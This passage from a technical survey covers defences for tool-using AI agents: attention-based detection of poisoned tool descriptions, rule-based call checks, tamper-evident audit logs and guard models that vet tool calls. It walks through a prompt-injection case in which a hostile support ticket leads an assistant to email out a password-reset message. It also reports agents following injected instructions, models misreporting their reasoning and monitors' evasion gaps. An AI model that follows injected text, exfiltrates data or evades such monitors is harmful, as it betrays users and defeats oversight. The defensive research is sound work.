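MindGuard divides the context into the user's request, each tool's definition and any earlier results. For each part s, it adds up the squares of the attention weights between that text and the proposed call, to get a score w(s). It first removes tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. For every tool s that the model did *not* call, it then calculates

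$$\alpha_s = \frac{w(s)}{w(\text{user's request}) + w(\text{called tool's definition})}$$

and flags the call if α exceeds a threshold. It does this separately for the choice of tool and for the arguments. If the calendar add-on scores 0.5 and the request and `send_message` score 0.2 each, then α = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. At a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would flag the call and name the calendar add-on as the source.

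The tests used hostile descriptions from MCPTox and open models with up to 14 billion parameters. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on:

| Threshold | Attacks detected | False positives, poisoned tool present | False positives, no poisoned tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 30.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 91.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 87.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

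At the strictest threshold, MindGuard missed about 36 of 289 attacks. At that setting, it would also raise about 40 false alarms a day for an assistant that makes 10,000 harmless calls. When it detected an attack, it identified the right tool in at least 95% of cases, so an administrator would know which server to remove. It took less than a second and needed no extra model calls. The study did not measure task success, which would depend on what the host does with a flagged call.

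CaMeL's planner trusts tool descriptions, so CaMeL would treat an address copied from a poisoned description as the user's own. In a worked example, MindGuard uses attention to trace such an address back to the description.

Few companies could use MindGuard at present, because customers can't see the attention weights of the main commercial models. The provider would have to run it, or the company would have to host an open model. Wang and colleagues also leave out calls to the poisoned tool itself, arguing that ordinary permission systems can catch those. That is optimistic, because many hosts run calls without asking the user.

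A high score shows that a tool's description influenced a call to another tool, but the description may be honest. It might, for example, tell the agent to look up a customer's address before sending a message. Instructions of this kind caused most of the text scanner's false alarms, but the MindGuard study gives no separate false-positive rate for them. The researchers argue that a description can hardly change a decision without drawing attention, but they call this a heuristic and did not test an adaptive attack designed to evade the measure.

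### Structured knowledge of actions

A host could also keep its own record of what an action needs, instead of relying on each tool's description. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with an ontology, a formal set of rules about kinds of actions and the conditions they depend on. The rules cover general actions such as sending an email, so the same rules apply to `send_message` and a competing mail tool. In these rules, an action can require a condition, make it true, make it false or check it.

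Before each call x, SecureGARD works out which required conditions it hasn't yet verified:

$$M = \text{Required}(x) \setminus \text{Verified}.$$

A call that goes beyond what the user authorised is *forbidden*. Any other call is *ready* if M is empty and *waiting* if not. The agent may try to meet a waiting call's missing condition before SecureGARD checks the call again.

Suppose the worker asks the assistant to send a file to a colleague, and an email in the mailbox gives a false address for her, labelled as already verified. The rule for sending email requires a verified recipient, and a claim in an email can't satisfy that rule. The call waits while the assistant looks her up in the company's contacts. Her real address is different, so SecureGARD forbids the original call. An ordinary permission check could have allowed that call, since the worker did ask to send her the file.

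The researchers started with a small ontology and added 24 rules from practice runs on AgentDojo. A language model proposed rules, and a logic checker and a separate set of runs could reject them. The rules then stayed fixed for the tests, which used AgentDojo and two further benchmarks, ASB and AgentDyn. The AgentDojo results cover all 97 of its tasks, including those used for practice, so the other two benchmarks are the fairer test. SecureGARD reduced attack success to zero in every setting, at very different costs:

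| Model and benchmark | Attack success without SecureGARD | Tasks completed without SecureGARD, no attack | Tasks completed with SecureGARD, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo | 27.3% | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, ASB | 49.1% | 51.7% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDyn | 50.0% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDojo | 2.8% | 87.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, ASB | 10.5% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
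| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDyn | 2.2% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

This trade-off looks good for GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, especially because the defended agent also completed 61.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 37.3% without the defence. For Qwen3.8-Flash on AgentDyn, SecureGARD prevented attacks that had succeeded 2.2% of the time, but it lowered ordinary task success by 47 percentage points. A company would accept that loss only if a successful attack were extremely damaging.

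It isn't clear that the structured knowledge deserves most of the credit. SecureGARD also alters suspicious parts of tool results before the planner reads them. In 477 attacked runs on AgentDojo, it did this in 421, and the agent proposed a step towards the attacker's goal in only 38. The rules rejected or delayed such a step in 13 runs. In 26 it went ahead, although none of those runs completed the attack. (Some runs contained several proposals, so these groups overlap.)

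When the researchers switched off the reasoning about verified conditions, attack success rose only to 0.21%, or one run in 477. They did not report a test without result filtering. The 24 learned rules made a clearer difference on ASB, where they reduced attack success from 4.3% to zero.

All these attacks were in tool results. The experiments show that structured knowledge can help an agent resist a false claim in an email, but they did not test false definitions supplied by a malicious server.

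### Attacks chosen by the defenders

The attack success rates from these studies can't be used to rank the defences, because no experiment ran all of them against the same attacks. ETDI has no measured rate, TrustDesc checked for hostile wording, MindGuard counted detections, and the other two measured what agents did after different kinds of injection.

The researchers also chose most of the attacks themselves. The Tool-Guard team wrote the poisoned descriptions for its main test, and several of MindGuard's developers had also created MCPTox. The SecureGARD team used other people's benchmarks but included no attack designed to get around its rules. This is hard to avoid when few shared tests of hostile definitions exist, and a defence that failed even these attacks would not be worth deploying. But a real attacker can read the paper first and use only descriptions that get past the defence.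 *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that attacks on call arguments can be designed to survive existing defences.

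## Studies of tool-call logs and what auditors can recover from them

When an attacker gets past the defences on tool definitions, the trace may be the only evidence of what happened. Companies use traces for live detection, investigation and accountability. A live monitor has to read the trace before the call runs. An investigator can wait, but needs to know which earlier text led to the call. Accountability also requires evidence that outsiders can trust, including who approved what.

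### What a useful record holds

Suppose the office assistant follows the hostile line in ticket 4812, finds a password-reset email and sends it to an outside address. A log of tool names and arguments would show two searches, a file read and a message, much like an ordinary reply to a customer. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scenario in which a hostile GitHub issue makes a coding agent steal credentials and delete a project's history, while the logs show only tool calls that look legitimate.

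A fuller record of the fourth call might look like this:

```json
{
  "event": 4,
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:42:07Z",
  "requested_by": "support-worker-17",
  "request": "Summarise ticket 4812",
  "tool": "send_message",
  "definition_hash": "9f2c...",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "helper@outside.example",
    "body": "Your password reset link is ..."
  },
  "argument_sources": {
    "recipient": "event 1, email from the customer",
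    "body": "event 3, password-reset email"
  },
  "policy_decision": { "rule": "mail-v3", "result": "allow" },
  "approval": null,
  "result": "sent"
}
```

The worker asked for a summary, but the assistant sent a message to an address that came from the customer's email. The company's rule allowed the call, and nobody approved it. The definition hash identifies the exact tool definition the model received, so an investigator can check whether the server's owner had rewritten it.

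The source of each argument is the hardest part to record. The host can trace an address the model copied exactly, but it can't easily trace a sentence the model paraphrased from three emails. It could ask the model where the sentence came from, but *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) advises against relying on the answer, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In the paper's design, the code around the model writes every record.

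Tracing a call to its source also doesn't show that the call was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates what influenced an action from what supports it. The customer's email influenced the call above, but it gave the assistant no authority to send anything.

Leaving a field out of a log is worse than leaving it empty. `"approval": null` means nobody approved the call, but if the format has no approval field, an auditor can't tell whether anybody did. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if all the relevant records lack a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains.

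### Live detection

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how much a monitor could detect from traces that researchers have already published. They ran no agents. Instead, they replayed recorded runs from three benchmarks through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against formal rules. One of their five rules is

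$$\square\,\forall a\,\big(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\big).$$

The square means "at every point in the trace" and the diamond means "at some earlier point", so every destructive action needs an earlier approval. The other rules require the same for payments, data leaving the system, changes to settings and the removal of protections.

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of harmful sequences of calls that each look harmless. But they also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, which is far too many for a monitor that blocks calls.

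Most of the false alarms came from information missing from the traces. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six of the 483 STAC attacks and two of the 571 R-Judge records. None of the three benchmarks had timestamps. When a trace doesn't record approvals, the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment, just as a simple list of risky tools would.

Shah and Kathrotia cite this study when they say that logs rarely include approvals and never include timestamps. That is accurate for these benchmarks, but it doesn't show what companies record. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, so they can't approve anything later. Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks whose rules require confirmation. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

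Rules that use provenance did better. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against all unapproved payments caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44.0% of harmless runs. A narrower rule, which flagged only payments to accounts that hadn't already appeared in the user's account data, caught 70.0% of attacks and flagged 24.0% of harmless runs. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

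The narrower rule creates a new weakness because attackers can forge the data it trusts. When the researchers planted one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account, 94.0% of the 403 attacks the rule had flagged passed. For a similar rule about email recipients, 99.0% of 203 flagged attacks passed. The researchers fixed this by trusting a value only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made itself. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the rule caught as many of the original attacks as before.

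The fix might not protect the office assistant. Under the email rule, an address counts as known if it has appeared in a sender field. If the attacker is the customer who wrote ticket 4812 and wants the password-reset email sent to the address the ticket came from, they don't need to forge anything, because a genuine `search_email` call has already returned that address.

### MCIP and its guard model

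A company could also train a model to recognise bad traces instead of writing rules by hand. Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCIP*, proposed both a log format for MCP and a guard model that learns from it. The format comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the context determines whether a flow of information is appropriate. Each record describes one flow in five parts:

| Part | The assistant answers the worker | The assistant leaks the email |
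|---|---|---|
| Sender | Assistant | Assistant |
| Recipient | Worker | Server that offers `send_message` |
| Data subject | Customer | Worker |
| Information type | Summary of the ticket | Password-reset email |
| Transmission principle | The worker asked for it | None that the worker agreed to |

A trace is an ordered list of these records, from the user's request to the final reply. A guard model can therefore look for a wrong recipient within one record, an unnecessary or missing step, or steps in the wrong order, such as reading data before checking who is asking.

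Nobody had deployed the format, so there were no real logs to learn from. Jing and colleagues took 2,000 conversations from a public collection of tool calls and had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite them as flow records. From these they built 13,830 synthetic examples covering ten kinds of risk and one safe class. They then trained xLAM-2-8b, an existing tool-calling model with 8 billion parameters, and named the result MCIP Guardian.

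| Test | xLAM-2-8b before training | MCIP Guardian | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the type of risk | 13.35% | 54.16% | 42.28% |
| Tells safe from unsafe | 57.43% | 75.73% | 67.37% |
| Names the type of risk, with unseen functions | 14.42% | 41.64% | 49.42% |
| Calls tools correctly | 72.04% | 65.79% | 56.89% |

The training worked, but the third row suggests that part of the gain was specific to the training data. The main test cases came from the same public collection as the training examples. On functions from a different collection, DeepSeek-R1, which had no special training, did better than MCIP Guardian.

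The lower tool-calling accuracy matters if a company uses MCIP Guardian both to plan the assistant's calls and to judge them, because the assistant will then make more mistakes. If the company uses it only to judge calls that another model proposes, the other model's accuracy is unaffected.

The 75.73% figure also can't be assumed to hold for real traffic, because ten of the benchmark's eleven classes are unsafe, while nearly all of an office assistant's calls are harmless. The researchers acknowledge that they did not simulate particular attack techniques, so the result doesn't show how the guard would perform against injections worded to evade it.

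MCIP's five parts do not include a time, an approval, a policy decision or the version of a tool definition. Kekatos and colleagues propose a format that adds times, approvals and the state of the system before and after each action. Later projects also protect records against tampering. Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before judging a call.

### Finding the step that went wrong

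Shah and Kathrotia open their argument for better logs by citing a benchmark in which the best method found the step that caused a failure only 14.2% of the time. The benchmark, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems.

They define the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ^(t) be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The decisive step is

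$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, or 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The researchers then gave the logs to language models in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly asking which half contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

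Newer models and methods do much better on the same logs. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated the three original methods with current models, and the halving method reached 37.5%. Their own program, DeFA, reached 52.7%. It works in four stages:

1. It links each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used.
2. A language model marks steps that may have broken the requirements of the task.
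3. The program traces where each suspected error came from and what it affected later.
4. The model picks the earliest error that would have changed the outcome if corrected.

In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent misread it at step 16, and the wrong answer appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly attributed the error to step 16.

The 14.2% therefore reflected limits of both the methods and the logs. Finding the exact step is still difficult. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, a 2026 study of long-running agents, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of software-engineering failures and came within three steps in 48.7%. An investigator could use such a model to decide which part of a log to read first.

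DeFA's highest score, 80.3%, needs more caution because it comes from 300 text runs in Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each failure in this benchmark was made by inserting one controlled error into a successful run, which gives reliable labels but can also leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that predictors using only limited information, such as a step's position or text, could match or beat GPT-4.1 on this benchmark. DeFA's results are consistent with this, since a model simply given the whole log scored about 70% on Who&When Pro but only 15% to 18% on Who&When.

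Identifying the agent that caused a failure is also less informative than it sounds. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o, acting as the judge, often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. On Who&When's hand-built system, its accuracy was 59.77% for identifying the agent but 6.90% for identifying the step.

The failures in Who&When are ordinary mistakes in answering questions, not attacks. In the theft on ticket 4812, the decisive error is the search for the password-reset email, the first step the assistant took on the attacker's behalf. An investigator would also want to find the customer's email that caused the search, although reading that email was not a mistake. A language model that reads the trace to find the cause also reads the hostile sentence, so an attacker could try to mislead the investigation the same way they misled the agent.

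### Recording more than tool calls

DeFA has to infer which step used which information. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording those links while the agent runs. They identify eight ways information moves into, out of or between the agent's stores, most of which a log of tool calls does not record. The eight include reading a tool result, condensing a long conversation, writing to long-term memory and restoring an earlier state.

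Suppose a worker tells an assistant never to send messages outside the company. Forty tool calls later, the host condenses the conversation and drops that instruction. The assistant then emails a customer. The tool log shows the email but not the condensing step that caused it, because that step wasn't a tool call.

In their design, each transfer produces a record with labels for the trustworthiness and sensitivity of what went in and what came out. They tested it on 240 scripted runs, half of them harmless. The other half contained six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each:

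| Records available | Faulty runs detected | False-positive rate | Exact cause found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| All transfers, without links between inputs and outputs | not reported | not reported | 48.3% |

(OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does.)

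The last row is the most useful for designers because it shows how much of the benefit depends on provenance. The 98.3% is less surprising, since the researchers chose faults that occur at the transfers their records cover. The 16.7% for tool calls equals 20 of 120 runs, the size of one fault group. A test with more faults in the tool calls themselves would have produced a higher figure. There were no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

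### Accountability

Finding the cause for internal use is easier than proving it to a customer or a court. Nian and colleagues list five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can assign responsibility:

| Condition | Question about ticket 4812 |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the assistant send, and to whom? |
| Lifecycle coverage | Did a rule block an earlier attempt, and did somebody approve a retry? |
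| Policy checkability | Did the message break a company rule? |
| Responsibility attribution | Which user, agent, tool and service were involved? |
| Evidence integrity | Could anybody have changed the record since? |

The second condition is easy to overlook. A log that contains only the final message looks the same whether the assistant sent it on the first attempt or reworded it after a rule blocked an earlier version.

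*Auditable Agents* is a position paper that takes most of its figures from other projects. It reports that a scanner called Agent Audit produced 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner rated 269 of the findings critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

The 617 findings are weak evidence about logging because the scanner looked for security flaws and did not test whether an auditor could reconstruct a run. Nian and colleagues argue that a project with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence group.

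### Tamper evidence and its limits

The fifth condition has a well-established technical solution, the hash chain. If r_i is the i-th record and H is a hash function, the logger calculates

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, r_i),$$

where ∥ means joining the two pieces of data. Each hash therefore depends on every record before it. If an employee later changes the recipient in record 4, h₄ changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who has a trusted copy of any of those hashes will see the mismatch. Without a trusted copy, the employee could recalculate the rest of the chain and leave no sign of the edit.

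A hash chain can expose only later changes to what the host recorded. An attacker who controls the host can falsely record that a worker approved a message and then hash that entry correctly. The chain also can't reveal a call that never reached the logger, or a copy of a message that a malicious tool secretly sends from its own server.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder that logs eight fields for each event: the proposed call, the policy decision, the human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code involved, and any delegation from another agent. They leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between models and may contain private information.

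The recorder protects events in three layers:

1. A hash chain links each event to the one before it.
2. After every 100 events, the recorder hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets an auditor verify one event without seeing the other 99.
3. The recorder combines that hash with the previous batch's and publishes the result on a blockchain, where the operator can't change it.

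The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

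The chain detected edits at nine of the ten test positions, which gives the 90%. It missed only edits to the final event, because there is no later hash to check that event against. The Merkle tree detected these too because the test log ended exactly at the end of a batch. In a running system, the newest events are in an unfinished batch, and an attacker who takes over the host could still change them.

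Recording took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. An assistant that makes 10,000 calls a day would add about 5 MB of records daily, plus the stored content. Publishing hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The researchers acknowledge that most companies don't need to publish hashes for internal audits. Publishing them is useful when two organisations disagree and have not agreed in advance on a neutral party to hold the evidence.

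The structured fields also made logs easier to search. When the researchers searched a plain log for the policy check on a particular destructive command, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the structured records returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote the queries and planted the incidents themselves, so searches in a real investigation would probably give less clear-cut results.

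Checking calls takes longer than recording them. *Auditable Agents* reports a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a program that scans each call, applies policies and writes signed, hash-chained records. This delay is negligible beside the seconds a model may take to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. For an assistant that makes 10,000 harmless calls a day, that rate would mean 120 false alarms daily, and the staff time needed to review them may cost more than the computing.

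### When logs are missing

An investigator may have only the agents' final text, for example when somebody has copied it into a report without its log. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing, which slightly biases each agent's choice of words as it writes. The bias forms a hidden signature that an auditor with the right key can detect.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. In a separate test without any agent identifiers, it scored 21.5% to 24.5% at naming agents, which is too low to assign blame, although other methods scored at most 4.2%.

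The operator also has to add the signatures before the incident, which requires control over how the model generates text. The signatures show which agent wrote a passage, but not which tools ran or whether anybody approved the calls. For example, they could link a summary of ticket 4812 to the office assistant but couldn't show that the assistant had also sent an email.

### Logging in MCP and in law

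MCP's 2026 changes make it easier to connect logs from different companies. The release candidate standardizes the names of three metadata fields from W3C Trace Context, a web standard for following a request from one program to another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host can attach an identifier to a `search_email` call, and the server can pass it on to its own database. If the host, server and database all export their logs, an investigator can view the whole sequence as one tree.

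The shared identifier helps most when everyone is honest. A malicious server can leave the secret copy of a message out of its log, and auditors can't tell from the identifier that anything is missing.

The same release deprecates MCP's logging feature, through which servers send log messages to clients. The recommended replacements are the standard error stream for local servers and OpenTelemetry for structured records. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the feature duplicates more capable tools and will be removed no earlier than 28 July 2027. This does little harm to security, because the messages are the server's own account of what it has done. The host still has to keep its own log of tool calls.

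Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, although, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. An assistant that summarises support tickets would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Until then, companies that log these systems in detail mostly do so for their own reasons or under other laws.

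### The privacy cost of full logs

A complete log of the theft on ticket 4812 contains the password-reset email, so anyone who can read the log can take what the attacker wanted. The log also contains the customer's messages and a detailed record of what the worker did that day.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes and keeping full text in encrypted or access-controlled storage. If the hashes had no key, an employee could hash every email address in the company directory and look for matches. Hashes can't replace the screenshots that some agents work from, because an auditor needs the image to see what the agent saw. Those images may show other people's data.

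Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read no others. But the operator derives those keys from a single key for the whole batch, so a court that obtains the batch key can read every event in the batch.

Deleting data is difficult for the same reason. If a customer asks the company to erase an email, the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key, because it could otherwise derive that event's key again. The email then becomes unreadable and the hash chain stays valid, but Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this would always satisfy the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Some metadata, such as the tool name and the time, remains in plain text.

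Long-term memory makes retention harder to limit. If the assistant saves a fact from ticket 4812, Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping the original conversation for as long as that memory exists, so that an investigator can trace the fact to its source, but the customer may want the conversation deleted much sooner.

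## Experiments with reasoning before a tool call runs

The log of ticket 4812 helps an investigator only after the password-reset email has left the company. A model that reasons about the tool call before the host runs it could stop the email from leaving.

Researchers have tested reasoning before a tool call in three forms. In *self-review*, the agent's own model writes down its reasoning before it proposes a call. A *blocking guard* is a separateGuard model that can stop the proposed call. A *feedback guard* also tells the agent why it objected, so that the agent can try something else. All three need a language model to predict what a call will do. An early source of that idea was ToolEmu (2023), which used a language model to simulate tools' responses so that researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without running real tools.

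### Self-review

Many agents already write some reasoning before calling a tool. In a common format called ReAct, each step consists of a thought, the name of a tool and its arguments. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents follow hostile text in tool results when no guard is present. GPT-4o completed 56.2% of the attackers' tasks on AgentDojo and 80.0% on ASB, a benchmark with agents for ten fields such as finance and medicine.

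In one recorded ASB run, the user asked for advice on communication and relationships, but a tool result also contained an attacker's request to manage a named patient's psychological data. The agent reasoned coherently but wrongly took the attacker's request as its starting point. It decided that its task now involved this patient and chose a tool called DestructiveMaintenance.

Mou and colleagues did not test agents without written thoughts, so their figures don't show whether the thoughts helped or hurt. The MCPTox experiments made that comparison for poisoned tool descriptions, and reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3. Some models have named an attack in their output and then carried it out. Self-review alone is therefore a weak defence, at least for the models in these tests.

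### ToolSafe

A guard has to judge one call at a time, but most earlier test sets labelled whole runs. Mou and colleagues therefore built TS-Bench, in which each item contains the user's request, the available tools, the steps so far and one proposed call. The label is 0 for safe, 0.5 for potentially unsafe or 1 for clearly unsafe. The rules depend on where the run came from:

| Source | Label 0 | Label 0.5 | Label 1 |
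|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful user requests | Any call for a harmless request | Other calls for a harmful request, such as a search | Calls to explicitly harmful tools for a harmful request |
| ASB | Ordinary tools | Attack tools that cause no severe damage | Aggressive attack tools |
| AgentDojo | Calls for the user's task | Not used | Calls for the attacker's task that change something |

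In the AgentDojo part of TS-Bench, the researchers left out calls that helped the attacker but changed nothing, because their effects were ambiguous. That rule would exclude the search for the password-reset email in ticket 4812, so a guard could score perfectly on this part without catching the theft at that step.

Their guard model, TS-Guard, starts from an open model with 7 billion parameters. It writes a short analysis and then answers three questions: whether the user's request is malicious, whether an outside attack led to the call, and how harmful the call is. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours the ones with higher rewards. The reward is

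$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(e_{\text{request}} + e_{\text{attack}} + e_{\text{rating}}\right),$$

where each e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Rewarding all three answers produced fewer false positives than rewarding the rating alone.

On the AgentDojo steps, TS-Guard caught 89.5% of unsafe calls. GPT-4o caught all of them, but its overall accuracy of 55.7% implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe calls, compared with about 7% for TS-Guard. These figures count a rating of 0.5 as an alarm. If the host acted only on a rating of 1, TS-Guard would catch 52.8% of unsafe calls.

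TS-Flow turns TS-Guard into a feedback guard by adding its analysis to the agent's context, after which the agent can revise its call. Mou and colleagues compared this with LlamaFirewall, a guard system that ends the whole task when it detects an attack. Both used TS-Guard as the judge. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of users' tasks completed:

| Agent and benchmark | No guard | Guard ends the task | Guard gives feedback |
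|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2% / 26.9% | 1.0% / 20.8% | 1.2% / 42.8% |
| GPT-4o, ASB | 80.0% / 48.0% | 5.5% / 46.6% | 6.2% / 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6% / 42.6% | 1.1% / 36.5% | 1.8% / 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB | 86.5% / 52.3% | 6.5% / 50.0% | 7.0% / 58.1% |

Feedback stopped almost as many attacks as ending the task did, and the agents got more of their users' work done. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the LlamaFirewall version also filtered inputs with a second detector.

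With two further ASB settings included, the average attack success rate fell from 69.6% to 5.0%, a drop of about 65 percentage points, or 93% of the successful attacks. The paper's headline figure, a 65% average reduction in harmful calls, understates this result. Task completion rose by about 7 points on average, somewhat less than the "approximately 10%" in the paper's summary. All these runs were under attack, so they don't show how the guard affects ordinary sessions.

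Attacks succeeded much less often when the agent received the guard's reasons as well as its safety rating. With Qwen2.5-14B, 26.0% of the ASB attacks still succeeded when the agent received only the rating, compared with 7.0% when it received the full analysis. But this also means that TS-Flow depends on the agent following the guard's advice, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to use it.

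Deployed guards avoid that dependence by blocking the call as well as explaining the decision. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model in Google's browser that can veto an action and then sends feedback to the planning model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding agent. When the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex denies an action, the main agent has to find a safer approach or ask the user.

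### StepGuard

Guards can also fail by leaning too far in one direction, blocking harmless calls or letting harmful ones through. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, tried to correct this with training examples that differ in a single decision. Applied to ticket 4812, one set of examples would contain four runs:

1. The assistant reads the hostile line and sends the password-reset email.
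2. It reads the same line and refuses to send anything.
3. It reads the same line, points out the problem and finishes the summary.
4. In a separate session with no attack, it uses `send_message` for a legitimate reply.

The shared beginning stops a guard from simply learning to flag every run that contains a hostile line. The legitimate reply should also keep it from treating every `send_message` call as dangerous. Language models wrote the runs, simulated the tools' responses and checked the labels, so the guard may have inherited their mistakes.

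StepGuard has 4 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues first trained it on 3,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on another 4,000. During the second stage, they gave extra weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model was getting wrong more often. Apart from a target, a small tolerance and limits on the weights, the weight for an example of class k is

$$\omega_k = 1 + 2\max\left(\text{Acc}_{\text{other}} - \text{Acc}_k,\ 0\right).$$

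If the model classifies 70% of safe cases and 85% of unsafe ones correctly, safe cases count about 1.3 times as much in the next update. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this weighting narrowed the gap between accuracy on safe and unsafe cases from 13 to 8 percentage points. It also raised task completion on AgentDojo from 85.3% to 90.7%, while attack success rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

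The researchers then put several guards in front of the same agent, based on Qwen3.6-35B. StepGuard blocked unsafe calls and told the agent to reconsider, but did not show it the reasons. For AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the table gives attack success and tasks completed. For AgentHarm, it gives a score for harmful actions and the share of harmless tasks completed:

| Guard | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | AgentHarm |
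|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% / 89.7% | 21.2% / 73.3% | 22.8 / 70.9% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% / 92.8% | 13.8% / 70.0% | 5.4 / 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% / 90.7% | 9.3% / 66.7% | 3.4 / 52.8% |

Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard reduced attack success by 77.3%, but this figure averages two quite different results. StepGuard prevented 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on AgentDojo, but only 56% on AgentDyn. Tasks in AgentDyn include helpful instructions from third parties, so a guard can't treat every instruction in a tool result as hostile. The same difficulty arises whenever an office assistant processes a customer's email that contains a reasonable request.

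The 77.3% figure excludes AgentHarm, a benchmark in which the user makes the harmful requests. On AgentHarm, the harmful-action score fell sharply, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell by 18 points. None of the guards performed well on this benchmark. ShieldAgent reduced the harmful-action score further, to 1.3, but let the agent finish only 18.7% of the harmless tasks.

### Which mistakes StepGuard makes

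Zheng and colleagues sorted all 575 mistakes that StepGuard made on recorded test cases. They give the percentages separately for the 307 false alarms and the 268 missed harmful cases:

| Main cause | Cases | Share of its group |
|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | |
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
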